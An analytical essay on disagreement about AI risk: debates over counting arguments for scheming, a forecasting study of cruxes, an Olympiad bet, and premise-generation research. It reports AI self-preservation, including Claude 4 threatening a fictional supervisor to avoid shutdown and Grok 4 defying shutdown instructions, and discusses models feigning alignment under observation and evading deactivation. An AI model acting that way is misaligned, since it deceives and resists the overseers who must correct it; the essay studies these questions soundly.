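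One commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* objected that Carlsmith had explained the quoted argument without endorsing it, and had warned against treating all models as equally likely. That is right, and the essay should have made it clear at the start. But Belrose and Pope later say that the hazy version has the same fault in a less precise form. They parody it with an equally hazy argument that there seem to be lots of ways to memorise and still do well in training, so that possibility should get substantial weight too.

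Carlsmith was willing to accept the hazy parody. He thought it would have been reasonable, before anyone had tried training large networks, to give a good deal of weight to memorising, and that being wrong about this doesn't show the reasoning was bad. He returned to the example of Bob, whose city has far more cinemas than golf courses. If we learned that Bob had recently played golf, we would have been wrong to bet on the cinema, but we still wouldn't know where he eats.

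The parody also leaves out a difference between the two cases. A network that has only memorised its training data will get new problems wrong, but a schemer would get them right, for its own reasons. So neural networks' success on unseen problems is excellent evidence against the parody's conclusion but much weaker evidence against scheming. Belrose and Pope write that deep learning is strongly biased towards generalising the way humans want, or it wouldn't be economically useful. Another commenter replied that its biases have nothing to do with what humans want as such. People have become fairly good at guessing how a network will generalise from given data, and when they guess wrong they collect different data and try again, which works for errors they can see.

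### Equal probability for what?

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake in both arguments to the principle of indifference. Gallow (2022), in *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances*, states such a principle as the rule that you should spread your credence uniformly over the possibilities you recognise. Belrose and Pope point out that the rule works for dice because people make dice to land on each face equally often. The rule also gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. If we spread our credence over a die's continuous range of orientations instead of its six faces, we would expect it to often come to rest on a corner. If we divided the future into "it happens" and "it doesn't", we would give every event a probability of 50%.

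A small example shows what this does to the argument about scheming. Suppose that exactly 1,000 goals would lead a model to do well in training. One is the goal its developers wanted, and the other 999 lead to scheming. (In reality, a model could also have a bad goal without being a schemer.)

We could give equal probability to the two types, aligned and scheming, which makes scheming 50% likely. Or we could give equal probability to each goal, which makes scheming 99.9% likely. We could also count programs. Suppose the model stores its goal as a string of 25 bits, and the aligned goal takes only 10 bits to specify while each scheming goal takes all 25. The aligned goal then leaves 15 bits free, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 strings produce it, while only one string produces each scheming goal.

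| What gets equal probability | Aligned | Scheming | Probability of scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each type of goal | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Each goal | 1 | 999 | 99.9% |
| Each 25-bit string | 32,768 | 999 | 3% |

The last row is equivalent to weighting each goal by 2 to the power of minus its length. All three rows include the same goals, and the same ones lead to scheming. The rows differ only in the measure over goals, which is the rule for assigning probability to each part of the range of possibilities. The counting argument needs a measure to reach its fourth step, and this is its missing premise. Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that the space of goals isn't well defined and needs a measure, and that he uses "count" as a loose approximation for it.

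### Counting programs instead of goals

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher whose earlier work Carlsmith discusses at length, objected in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. He asked readers to find the flaw in an argument about learning from data points that lie on a straight line. The argument is that there is only one way to learn the line but many ways to memorise the points, because a program that memorises them can do anything elsewhere, so training will produce memorising. Hubinger answered that there are a huge number of ways to learn the line, since one can take the simplest program that draws it and keep adding comments that don't affect what it does.

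Another commenter illustrated this with rough numbers for a network with one megabyte of memory. A table of the training data fills half the memory and leaves four million bits free, while a simple rule takes up one kilobyte and leaves nearly eight million. There are therefore about 2^3,992,000 times as many versions of the simple rule as of the table. So a count of programs predicts that networks will generalise, and the parody no longer works against this kind of count.

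Hubinger's repair keeps the form of the counting argument but changes what the argument depends on. Suppose that one of the 999 scheming goals takes 5 bits instead of 25. About a million strings now produce it, and the probability of scheming rises from 3% to 97%. The other 998 goals make almost no difference. So having many scheming goals matters mainly because it improves the chance that one of them is very short. In a later exchange under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, one commenter, apparently Steven Byrnes, called counting and simplicity two sides of the same coin. His opponent asked what counting still contributed if simplicity set the weights. I don't think anyone gave a good answer, except that one always needs some kind of measure.

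It is hard to say whether any scheming goal really is shorter. Carlsmith thinks schemers probably can have simpler goals, but only very slightly simpler ones. A capable model has to understand honesty, reward and human values whatever its goal is, so the only extra information it needs to pursue one of these is a pointer to a concept it already has. Even if the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts (about a quadrillion), 50 bits are enough to pick one out. If each bit takes one parameter, that is one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion parameters.

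But a 50-bit difference is negligible only as a share of the model's total size. Under Hubinger's weighting, each extra bit halves the probability, so a goal that is 50 bits shorter is about a quadrillion times as likely. Hubinger and Carlsmith could agree on the length of every goal and still reach opposite conclusions about which one training will produce. The measure therefore has to include a claim about how strongly training responds to length, and Carlsmith explicitly declines to assume that a model's probability is proportional to its simplicity.

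He thinks the extra reasoning a schemer has to do probably matters more. The schemer has to work out that performing well serves its goal, and keep checking whether it could safely stop pretending. If the first task alone takes ten of the 10,000 steps a model can perform for each input, it uses 0.1% of the available computation. On his more cautious estimate, a simpler goal would save at most 0.0001% of the parameters. He admits both effects could be too small to matter.

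Belrose rejected Hubinger's whole framework as the wrong formalism for neural networks and complained of never having seen any mathematics behind the counting argument for scheming. This criticism seems fair, if limited. Training a network adjusts the parameters of a fixed structure, and nobody in the exchange showed that this amounts to picking programs at random. Hubinger, who was defending a style of reasoning, said himself that he had no airtight proof that deception was likely in neural networks and that many of his assumptions could be wrong.

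### Whether a model has a goal to count

The dispute so far rests on the assumption that a model has a goal. Belrose and Pope question this too, for a reason connected to the principle of indifference. The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed saving the principle by applying it only to whatever is most basic in the order of explanation. If a model's goal explains its behaviour, we could be indifferent between goals without being indifferent between behaviours, which would save the argument for scheming but not the parody about memorising.

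Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's proposal, but they argue that it wouldn't help anyway because behaviour is more basic than goals. They think a network learns many habits, triggered by different situations, and people describe some patterns in these habits as a goal. They call this view goal reductionism and the opposing view goal realism. They also think a model with a separate slot where training could put any goal would be inefficient, because it would have to keep information useful only for goals it doesn't have.

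Their best example is a hospital planning system that asks a language model for many possible plans, scores each one for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. The system contains an explicit objective. If it searched through vastly more plans, they expect it would find ones that fool the scorer, such as a plan in which the staff clean the operating theatre forever and never operate. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling surgery. So a system can search very hard for something that scores well on an inner objective without pursuing that objective in any flexible or cunning way.

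This is a real objection to the picture of a goal slot, but it is weaker against scheming in general. One commenter pointed out that people have something like goals, and people scheme, whatever the right philosophical account of goals is. Another gave the example of a chess program, which we could describe with an enormous table of positions and moves, although "it is trying to win" predicts nearly the same moves in far fewer words. If some long-term aim predicts a future system's behaviour similarly well, that behaviour will be just as dangerous even if the aim is, as reductionists can say, only a summary of it.

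Belrose and Pope have a point about how many systems will be like that, and Carlsmith partly agrees. He thinks a model's goals will quite likely be a tangle of habits and impulses, and he suspects that scheming may need an unusually coherent kind of goal-directedness. His 25% estimate is conditional on the model having it.

### What the two sides ended up disputing

Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously in future AI systems is perhaps 0.1% or less. This is 250 times lower than Carlsmith's 25%, but his figure is conditional on the model being goal-directed and situationally aware, and theirs isn't. If only 0.4% of future systems met his conditions, and none of the others could scheme, a 25% chance for those that did would come to 0.1% overall. I doubt that Belrose and Pope would accept 25% even for systems that met his conditions. Still, some of the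 gap must come from their doubts about goals, and arguments about counting won't remove that part of it.

Belrose and Pope do agree with Carlsmith and Hubinger that one can't give every possible function the same probability. They also agree that direct evidence about whether training works against schemers would settle the matter. Carlsmith granted that evidence that it does could easily make schemers seem quite unlikely overall, even if the counting argument was a good reason to worry before that evidence came in. He thought Belrose and Pope should argue directly that training works against schemers, but their essay gives this claim only a few lines. They say first that networks behave like collections of shallow networks, which would struggle with long chains of reasoning. They also say that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas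 a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically on noticing a subtle sign that it could escape. Both points are worth pursuing, but neither is enough by itself to bring the probability of scheming anywhere near 0.1%. The first also looks less convincing for models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

The exchange didn't settle how likely scheming is, given that we don't know what training favours. Carlsmith thinks this uncertainty is a reason to take scheming seriously. Belrose and Pope think that without the principle of indifference there is very little reason to worry. But refuting an argument for a claim doesn't make the claim improbable, so their very low estimate of the probability of scheming needs evidence about training just as much as a high one would. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a 2026 post, describes the general form of such arguments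 as inferring from there being many more Xs than Ys that X is much more likely, "absent any strong reason to expect Ys". People can accept that description and still disagree about whether the way developers train models already gives us a strong reason to expect Ys.

### What experiments can test

One commenter in the later exchange cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues as evidence that training doesn't pick goals blindly. A system trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand edge learned to go right instead of to get the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training games fixed this. Astronomically many strange rules would also have fitted those games, but the system learned the intended one. The reply, again apparently from Byrnes, was that a system like this can't scheme. Its training could rule out "go right" because a system with that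 goal misses some coins when the coin is moved. A system that understands its situation could perform perfectly with almost any long-term goal, so more varied examples wouldn't rule the goal out. The experiment therefore supports Belrose and Pope about ordinary mistakes but doesn't settle the case of a situationally aware model.

Language models are closer to that case. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes how developers might argue that a system is safe because it lacks the situational awareness or the reasoning needed to scheme. It warned that the leading systems were already on the verge of such reasoning, though only in a form that people could easily oversee if they made the effort. People disagree about how far newer models recognise that they are being tested. *Eval Awareness vs. Eval Paranoia* (2026), by someone who builds alignment tests full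 time, argues that the leading models aren't very aware of being tested, and that people sometimes mistake other behaviour for consistent awareness. The distinction matters because a schemer has to tell tests from real opportunities. A model that suspects a test everywhere would behave oddly, but it would have no reason to behave worse when nobody was watching.

The 2025 experiments on shutdown and blackmail bear on whether models act on aims beyond their task. Claude 4 threatened a fictional supervisor to prevent its own shutdown, which no one had asked it to do. That makes Carlsmith's second condition somewhat more believable, but a model could also act this way to finish its current task. The shutdown tests are even weaker evidence, since wanting to finish a set of maths problems is an aim within the episode.

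In those tests, an instruction to allow shutdown also worked far better on GPT-5 and o3 than on Grok 4. The strict counting argument gives no reason to expect this difference, because it is about how many goals would do well in training and leaves out how any particular company trains. The difference therefore suggests that the details of training matter a good deal. It is weaker evidence about which of the models, if any, is a schemer, because a careful schemer would allow the shutdown, as GPT-5 did, and so would a model that just follows instructions. Grok 4's open defiance is a problem for its developers, but it would not help a schemer hide bad intentions.

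The same difficulty affects the study by Alparslan and colleagues, in which GPT-4o flagged fewer answers by the end of reinforcement learning. If GPT-4o's judgements were reliable, this fall is some evidence that this kind of training doesn't push a small model towards scheming. With a much more capable model, a fall could also mean that the model had become better at giving the answers people want.

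To get around this, researchers can change what the model believes about its situation. *Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and Nellessen, 2026) presents a method for detecting models that only pretend to be aligned. Researchers train the model further on invented documents to convince it that there is no effective oversight, which gives it an incentive to act on preferences it would otherwise hide. The method doesn't require reading the model's reasoning, building a highly realistic test or intervening in its internal workings. If a model behaved worse after this training, that would be good evidence that its behaviour depends on whether it expects to be caught. It wouldn't show that the model wanted power, since people also drive faster when they think there are no speed cameras, and they have other motives. Good behaviour wouldn't prove much unless the researchers could show that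 the model believed the documents.

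## Organised attempts to find the premise that divides the two sides

Experiments on AI models can test a premise, but they can't identify which premise divides two groups of people. One way to find it is to bring the groups together and ask each what would change its mind. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a thorough attempt, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023.

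### Two groups and one question

The institute had held a forecasting tournament the year before. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither side persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments, so the institute then recruited a smaller group and asked each participant to do more work.

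Eleven participants were sceptics from the tournament (nine superforecasters and two domain experts), who had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1%. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The institute recruited most of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the project, and expected them to put the probability above 10%. The gap between the groups was there by design, so the study can't show how common either view is.

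Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on a forum, and met in pairs on video calls where each had to summarise the other's view.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or world output below a trillion dollars a year for at least a million years. Carlsmith's conclusion is broader because it also covers a world where AI systems hold all the power and billions of people live on. The sceptics often argued that killing everybody is very hard, which is a good objection to the institute's version but has little bearing on Carlsmith's.

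The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because of how policymakers and the public were responding to AI, which had little to do with the sceptics' arguments.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. At the end, the participants listed the best arguments on each side, and each group's account of the other's arguments largely matched what the other group had said. The sceptics knew that the concerned group relied on instrumental convergence and the difficulty of alignment, but they weren't convinced.

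### Scoring a crux

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them events that might happen by 2030. The institute turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour. For each, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened.

A good crux has to be reasonably likely and has to matter if it happens. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two in a measure called the value of information. Let *U* be the catastrophe and *C* the possible crux:

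value = P(*C*) × *D*(P(*U* given *C*), P(*U*)) + P(not *C*) × *D*(P(*U* given not *C*), P(*U*))

Here *D*(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)), which is zero when *p* and *q* are equal and grows as they move apart. In their example, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show the ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. With logarithms to base 10, the question is worth about 0.0045 to her. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217, so the question gives her about 2% of that. The concerned group's best questions typically gave a similar share.

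The table shows six of the questions. Every figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row needn't fit together exactly.

| Event (by 2030 unless stated) | Its probability: concerned / sceptics | Concerned group's risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics' risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid deactivation | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
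| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Experts accept an in-principle solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence | 65% / 14% | 21% / 21% | 0.15% / 0.1% |
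| World output grows by more than 15% in a year (by 2070) | 43% / 2% | 26% / 19.8% | 0.5% / 0.1% |

The row on instrumental convergence gives little reason to expect that testing the thesis would settle the matter. The groups disagreed strongly about whether four demonstrations would appear, and both regarded the thesis as important. Yet the question had no informational value for the median person on either side. One concerned participant said such a demonstration wouldn't be very difficult to produce. A sceptic had already reviewed a paper that claimed to have one, and thought more of them would only mean that people wouldn't trust AI to act on its own. In Thorstad's terms, four examples would support the claim that some systems pursue instrumental values, but wouldn't show that they pursue them to catastrophic lengths.

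Economic growth fails as a shared crux for another reason. Every sceptic gave explosive growth a lower probability than any concerned participant did, but the participants disagreed about what it would mean for the risk. Ten thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four expected no effect. Some took it as a sign that people had learned to control very powerful AI, others as a sign that dangerous AI was close.

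### The best crux, and why it closes so little of the gap

The first question in the table did most to bring the groups together. It asks whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation will find all three abilities by the end of 2030. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, counting both the quick and the longer version.

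Rosenberg and colleagues work through one typical pair under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, gives catastrophe a 0.2% chance, and Yael gives it 22.9%. If METR reports the abilities, Blake's estimate would rise to 0.22% and Yael's to 30.5%, widening the gap. If it doesn't, their estimates would fall to 0.196% and 19.4%, narrowing it. Blake gives the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which the institute averages to about 22%. Using that average as the probability of the finding, the expected gap shrinks by about one percentage point, or 5%.

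Even this narrowing depends on whose probability we use. By Yael's own probability, her possible later estimates have to average out to her present one, and Blake's estimate hardly moves, so she should expect no narrowing. By Blake's probability, the gap should shrink by nearly two points. All of the expected narrowing therefore comes from their different predictions about what METR will find.

The sceptics' low starting estimates also limited how far any question could have moved them in expectation. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to learning something that would raise their estimate to 1%. The low scores for every near-term question therefore partly reflect those starting estimates.

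Another question was whether three of five well-known alignment researchers would halve their estimates. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change theirs. Both groups thought this unlikely, so waiting to find out would mainly make the concerned group more worried, and the typical pair's disagreement would grow by about 10%.

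### Agreement over a thousand years

Despite their different headline numbers, both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains (the sceptics gave this a 90% chance, the concerned group 88%). They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics, and powerful systems that nobody deploys widely.

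The institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. The concerned group put the chance of at least one of them happening in the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) concludes, as its main lesson from the project, that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the long run.

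I would be careful with that lesson, because the question changed in two ways at once.

The institute widened the set of outcomes and lengthened the period. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final median is about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider set by 2100, it is less than five times as high (35% against 7.6%), and over a thousand years it is a third higher. Most of the fall in the ratio comes from counting milder disasters, some of which the sceptics blame on human misuse of AI. The gap in percentage points grows from about 20 to 27 when these milder disasters are included, then falls to 10 when the period is extended to a thousand years.

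### Which claim needs the evidence

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that something would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group found it more extraordinary to claim that humans would go on flourishing beside something much cleverer than themselves, given how bad the arrival of humans had been for other large mammals.

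A concerned participant described the two habits of thought as "default-success" and "default-failure". A sceptic multiplies the probabilities of everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while a concerned person multiplies the probabilities of everything that must go right for humanity to survive, and both get a small number. Carlsmith's six premises invite the first calculation, and the four survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues invite the second.

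### The cruxes since 2023

Most of the questions run until 2030, so they can't resolve "no" yet, and people may well dispute a "yes". A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked what avoiding deactivation meant. It could mean that when someone shuts down one copy, other copies start a new one, or it could mean breaking into secure private computing clusters, which the reader thought would take a team of human engineers. So two people could look at the same test in 2026 and disagree about whether the best crux had resolved.

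Some evidence already exists on whether people change their estimates as they say they will. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would hardly change their estimates. Several of them later lowered their estimates because politicians were paying attention, in one case from 60% to 30%. Forecasts also varied with the time spent on them. In ten-minute forecasts, the concerned group's median was that two escalating AI disasters would raise the risk to 37%. When the group had an hour, its median was that the disasters would lower the risk to 17%.

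The earlier tournament provides a firmer test, though it involved different questions and a larger group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups badly underestimated how soon AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The median superforecaster expected this in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, but it happened in 2025. The institute reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The experts did better on this question, but the other questions evidently offset their advantage.

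### The 2021 conversations and the Olympiad

Two people on the concerned side of the debate had already made a forecast about the same contest. In late 2021 Yudkowsky held long written discussions with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Richard Ngo (then at OpenAI) and others to find out why they disagreed about how hard alignment is and how suddenly AI will become powerful. Ngo hoped that systems could become good enough at research to help with alignment before they became dangerous. Yudkowsky thought the planning needed for such work was itself the dangerous part.

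Yudkowsky's dispute with Christiano was mainly about speed. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy fairly smoothly, with plenty of visible effects before it could overpower anyone. Yudkowsky thought its largest effects might come abruptly and late. Both views allow for years of ordinary-looking progress first, so they had trouble finding near-term predictions they disagreed on.

Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records the one clear difference they did find. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. They bet credit instead of money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get one bit, because he had given the event twice the probability. If none did, Christiano would get only log₂(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bits, because both had expected that result.

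In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes an OpenAI researcher saying that the company's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools or internet. Yudkowsky therefore gained one bit of evidence in his favour, which means that an observer who had trusted both men's forecasts equally should now favour Yudkowsky's by two to one on this evidence alone.

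Christiano had also put 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem, and the result depended on how he had defined "hardest". He would have preferred to choose the problem after seeing the exam, but he committed to a rule that picked problem 6 unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case it picked problem 3. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system solved problem 6, which the company called the hardest of the year. But problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so the rule picked problem 3, which the system did not solve.

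The gold medal settled little about risk. Christiano had said beforehand that it might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. If nothing else changed, his estimate of the risk by that date would be 1.6 times as high, but the result wouldn't bear on whether such systems would be misaligned. He also wrote that neither of them had thought about the question carefully, so it would be reasonable not to update much. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the result revealed little even about capabilities, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved at the time.

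### Going through a list of claims

In 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin", a list of 43 reasons to expect disaster. Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team then anonymously recorded how much they agreed with each one. This comes close to the purpose of a reconstruction, which is to find the premises on which the two sides disagree.

They mostly agreed that human-level ability is not a natural stopping point for AI and that a misaligned superintelligence could easily take over. They also agreed that someone had to end the period of danger, but mostly rejected the claim that survival requires a "pivotal act", a single drastic step by a small group that stops anyone else from building dangerous AI. They disagreed on whether people could cooperate to avoid building such systems, and on whether narrower AI could do enough to help.

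These were only eight researchers, and they already took the danger seriously. Still, they accepted much of the technical case and disagreed with Yudkowsky largely over what people and institutions could do about the danger. Several of the institute's sceptics similarly complained that the concerned group underrated how strongly humanity would react.

### Why listing the premises didn't end the disagreement

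Rosenberg and colleagues allow that the participants may have listed the wrong premises, and invite readers to find better ones. The 2030 deadline also ruled out the premise that seems to divide the groups most, which is how long AI would take to go from doing most work to running the world. Forecasting questions also can't capture every kind of premise. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on AI debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The ratio between the groups in the institute's results fell sharply once milder disasters counted, which shows how much a definition can matter. But with 250 suggestions and eight weeks, it is unlikely that the participants all overlooked one simple near-term fact.

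Another possibility is that the groups interpret the evidence the same way but started from different prior probabilities. More evidence can then widen the gap between their estimates in percentage points. Suppose they observe something ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. A sceptic at 0.12% goes to 1.2% and a concerned person at 20% goes to 71%, so the gap grows from about 20 points to about 70.

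Answers to the METR question suggest that the groups disagree about what the same observation would show, as well as having different priors. If only the priors differed, a positive finding should multiply everyone's odds of catastrophe by the same factor, compared with a negative one. Going by the medians, it multiplies the sceptics' odds by about ten and the concerned group's by only about 1.1, though individuals vary and Blake would barely move. Some concerned participants already expected these abilities, and a few thought that finding them in a test would be good news because it would mean the testing worked.

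The least flattering explanation is that the stated premises aren't why people hold their views. Each group's most informative question about the years before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. That looks like loyalty, but the institute suggests more charitably that if people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, they have probably seen something that would convince you too. This seems right but incomplete. The estimates that moved because of policy are harder to explain this way, since those participants had misjudged what would change their own minds. Even premises that people state accurately may be a poor guide to what changes their minds.

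Whether to trust long theoretical arguments about the future is a better candidate for the dividing premise than any of the listed cruxes. The sceptics could restate the case for instrumental convergence but gave it little weight, because they thought such arguments usually fail at some step. The concerned group trusted them more and trusted historical comparisons less. The arguments in the earlier sections all depend on the premise that such reasoning is a good guide to something that has never happened. The institute wants to test part of this by checking whether people who trust theoretical arguments make more accurate forecasts. A concerned participant could fairly object that accuracy on ordinary questions is weak evidence of accuracy about AI, but a sceptic would see that objection as another theoretical argument.

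## Language models asked to supply one missing premise

People in the Forecasting Research Institute's study took weeks to come up with about 250 possible cruxes. A language model could write as many in minutes, but the list would be useful only if it included premises the argument depends on. Researchers have tested models' ability to find such premises on a much simpler task, in which a system gets a premise and a claim and has to supply the missing step between them. *Implicit Premise Generation with Discourse-aware Commonsense Knowledge Models* (Chakrabarty, Trivedi and Muresan, 2021) illustrates the task with a Sherlock Holmes story. A dog in a stable didn't bark enough to wake anyone when a visitor took out a horse at night, so the dog must have known the visitor well. The missing premise is that dogs generally bark when someone comes in, unless they know the person.

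### Choosing between two premises

Freely written premises are hard to score because people fill the same gap in very different ways. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2017) therefore turned the task into a choice between two premises. Other teams competed on this version in 2018.

Paid online workers read 5,000 readers' comments on New York Times debates and reduced the arguments in them to a reason and a claim. One commenter, for example, argued that declawing cats should be illegal because cats need their claws for defence and instinct. Workers then invented a premise that would make the same reason support the opposite claim, such as "most house cats don't face enemies". Finally, they changed that premise as little as possible to make it support the original claim, which gave "most house cats face enemies". This produced 1,970 items, each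 with a reason, a claim and two similar premises, only one of which makes the reason support the claim.

The method finds premises that matter, because reversing them reverses the conclusion, but it leaves out arguments for which nobody could think of such a premise. The correct answer is the premise the argument relies on, even if that premise is false. For example, one commenter argued that marijuana isn't a gateway drug because milk isn't one either, even though most people drink milk as children. The correct answer is that milk is similar to marijuana, and the incorrect one is that milk is not marijuana.

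Habernal and colleagues tried 100 of the items on 173 people, who chose correctly 79.8% of the time on average. Those with extensive training in reasoning got 90.9%. Familiarity with the topic made no significant difference. The best computer system in the paper got 56%, barely better than guessing.

By 2019 BERT, a language model from Google, had reached 77% accuracy in its best run. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, showed that it relied on clues in the wording. In 64% of the items, the word "not" appeared in only one of the two premises, and that premise was the right one 61% of the time. Other common words, such as "is" and "do", gave weaker clues. When Niven and Kao trained BERT on the pairs of premises alone, without the arguments, it still reached 71%.

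Niven and Kao removed the clues by adding a copy of each item with the claim negated and the answers swapped, so that each answer option was right once and wrong once. BERT's best score fell to 53% and its average to 50%. They concluded that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. Today's models are far more capable, but a high score on a multiple-choice test can still come from clues in the options rather than from understanding the argument.

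### Writing the premise

As far as Chakrabarty and colleagues knew, nobody before them had built a system to write the missing premise. The 2018 dataset was too small to train on, so they trained a language model called BART on about 50,000 very short stories with a missing middle, treating the opening as the premise and the ending as the claim. In one story, Alex wants to attend an Ivy League college and gets in, and the missing middle is that he applied to Harvard. Their best version also used another model's predictions about what the people involved wanted.

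Crowdworkers judged the model's answers for 150 arguments from three datasets and found 56% to 66% of them plausible, depending on the dataset. They were supposed to check that each premise was grammatical, relevant and consistent with common sense, and that it completed the argument.

The last requirement is easy to overlook. Given the argument that vaccinations save lives and should therefore be mandatory for all children, the best version added the premise that vaccinations are the best way to prevent childhood diseases. Many opponents of mandatory vaccination would accept that premise but reject one the argument still leaves out, that the state should require whatever best prevents disease.

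### Checking the steps with logic

In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, Feng and Hunter (2026) replaced the crowdworkers with a program that checks whether the claim follows. They gave the language model DeepSeek v3.2 a premise and a claim, and asked for one, two or three linking statements of under ten words each. The statements had to lead from the premise to the claim without repeating the claim.

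The checker first turns each sentence into a graph of who does what, then rewrites the graph as small statements joined by "and" and "not". "A tiger is walking in the cage" becomes roughly "the tiger walks" and "the walking is in the cage". It then compares each small statement in the claim with those in the premises, and treats the closest pair as identical if their meanings are similar enough. If the claim is that a tiger is moving, "tiger moves" and "tiger walks" get a similarity of 0.85, so they count as the same statement at a threshold of 0.6. The checker also looks for contradictions between matched statements. Finally, a logic solver tests whether the resulting argument is valid.

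Feng and Hunter used arguments from the 2018 task and short stories like those Chakrabarty and colleagues had used. For each setting, the table shows how often the checker accepted the claim on 250 items where the right answer was that the claim follows.

| What the checker received besides the stated premise | Debate arguments | Short stories |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.6% | 49.6% |
| The dataset's own correct premise | 29.2% | 52.0% |
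| One step from the model | 48.0% | 62.4% |
| Two steps | 49.6% | 66.0% |
| Three steps | 56.0% | 71.6% |

On the debate arguments, the checker accepted 69 claims with nothing added and 140 with three steps. With the dataset's own premises, it accepted only four more arguments and six more stories than with nothing added. People with training in reasoning choose the right premises for such arguments about nine times out of ten, so it's unlikely that nearly all of the dataset's premises are bad.

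The way the checker works partly explains the low scores. The steps are mostly plain statements, so a claim usually passes only if each part of it closely matches something in the premises. In one argument, a reader who looks forward to the comments under articles claims that comment sections have not failed. The correct premise is that they are a welcome distraction from the reader's work. A person can see the connection, but nothing in that premise closely matches "failed". A chain of three statements gives the claim more to match, and the instruction to finish with the claim pushes the model towards the claim's own vocabulary. So the score partly measures how well the checker can follow the wording rather than how good the premise is.

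The stories suggest the same thing. One opens with Jane, a professor who teaches piano, and ends with her spending the morning over coffee and a book. Openings like this don't entail their endings, which is why the stories need a middle. Yet the checker accepted about half of the endings without one, and by ordinary logical standards most of those acceptances must be mistakes.

A more favourable explanation is that the datasets' premises also leave gaps. "Most house cats face enemies" doesn't justify a ban on declawing without a further premise about what the law should forbid, and a longer chain could supply that premise. Both explanations may be partly right. Researchers could tell them apart by asking people to judge the chains, or by giving the checker chains that use the right words but reason badly.

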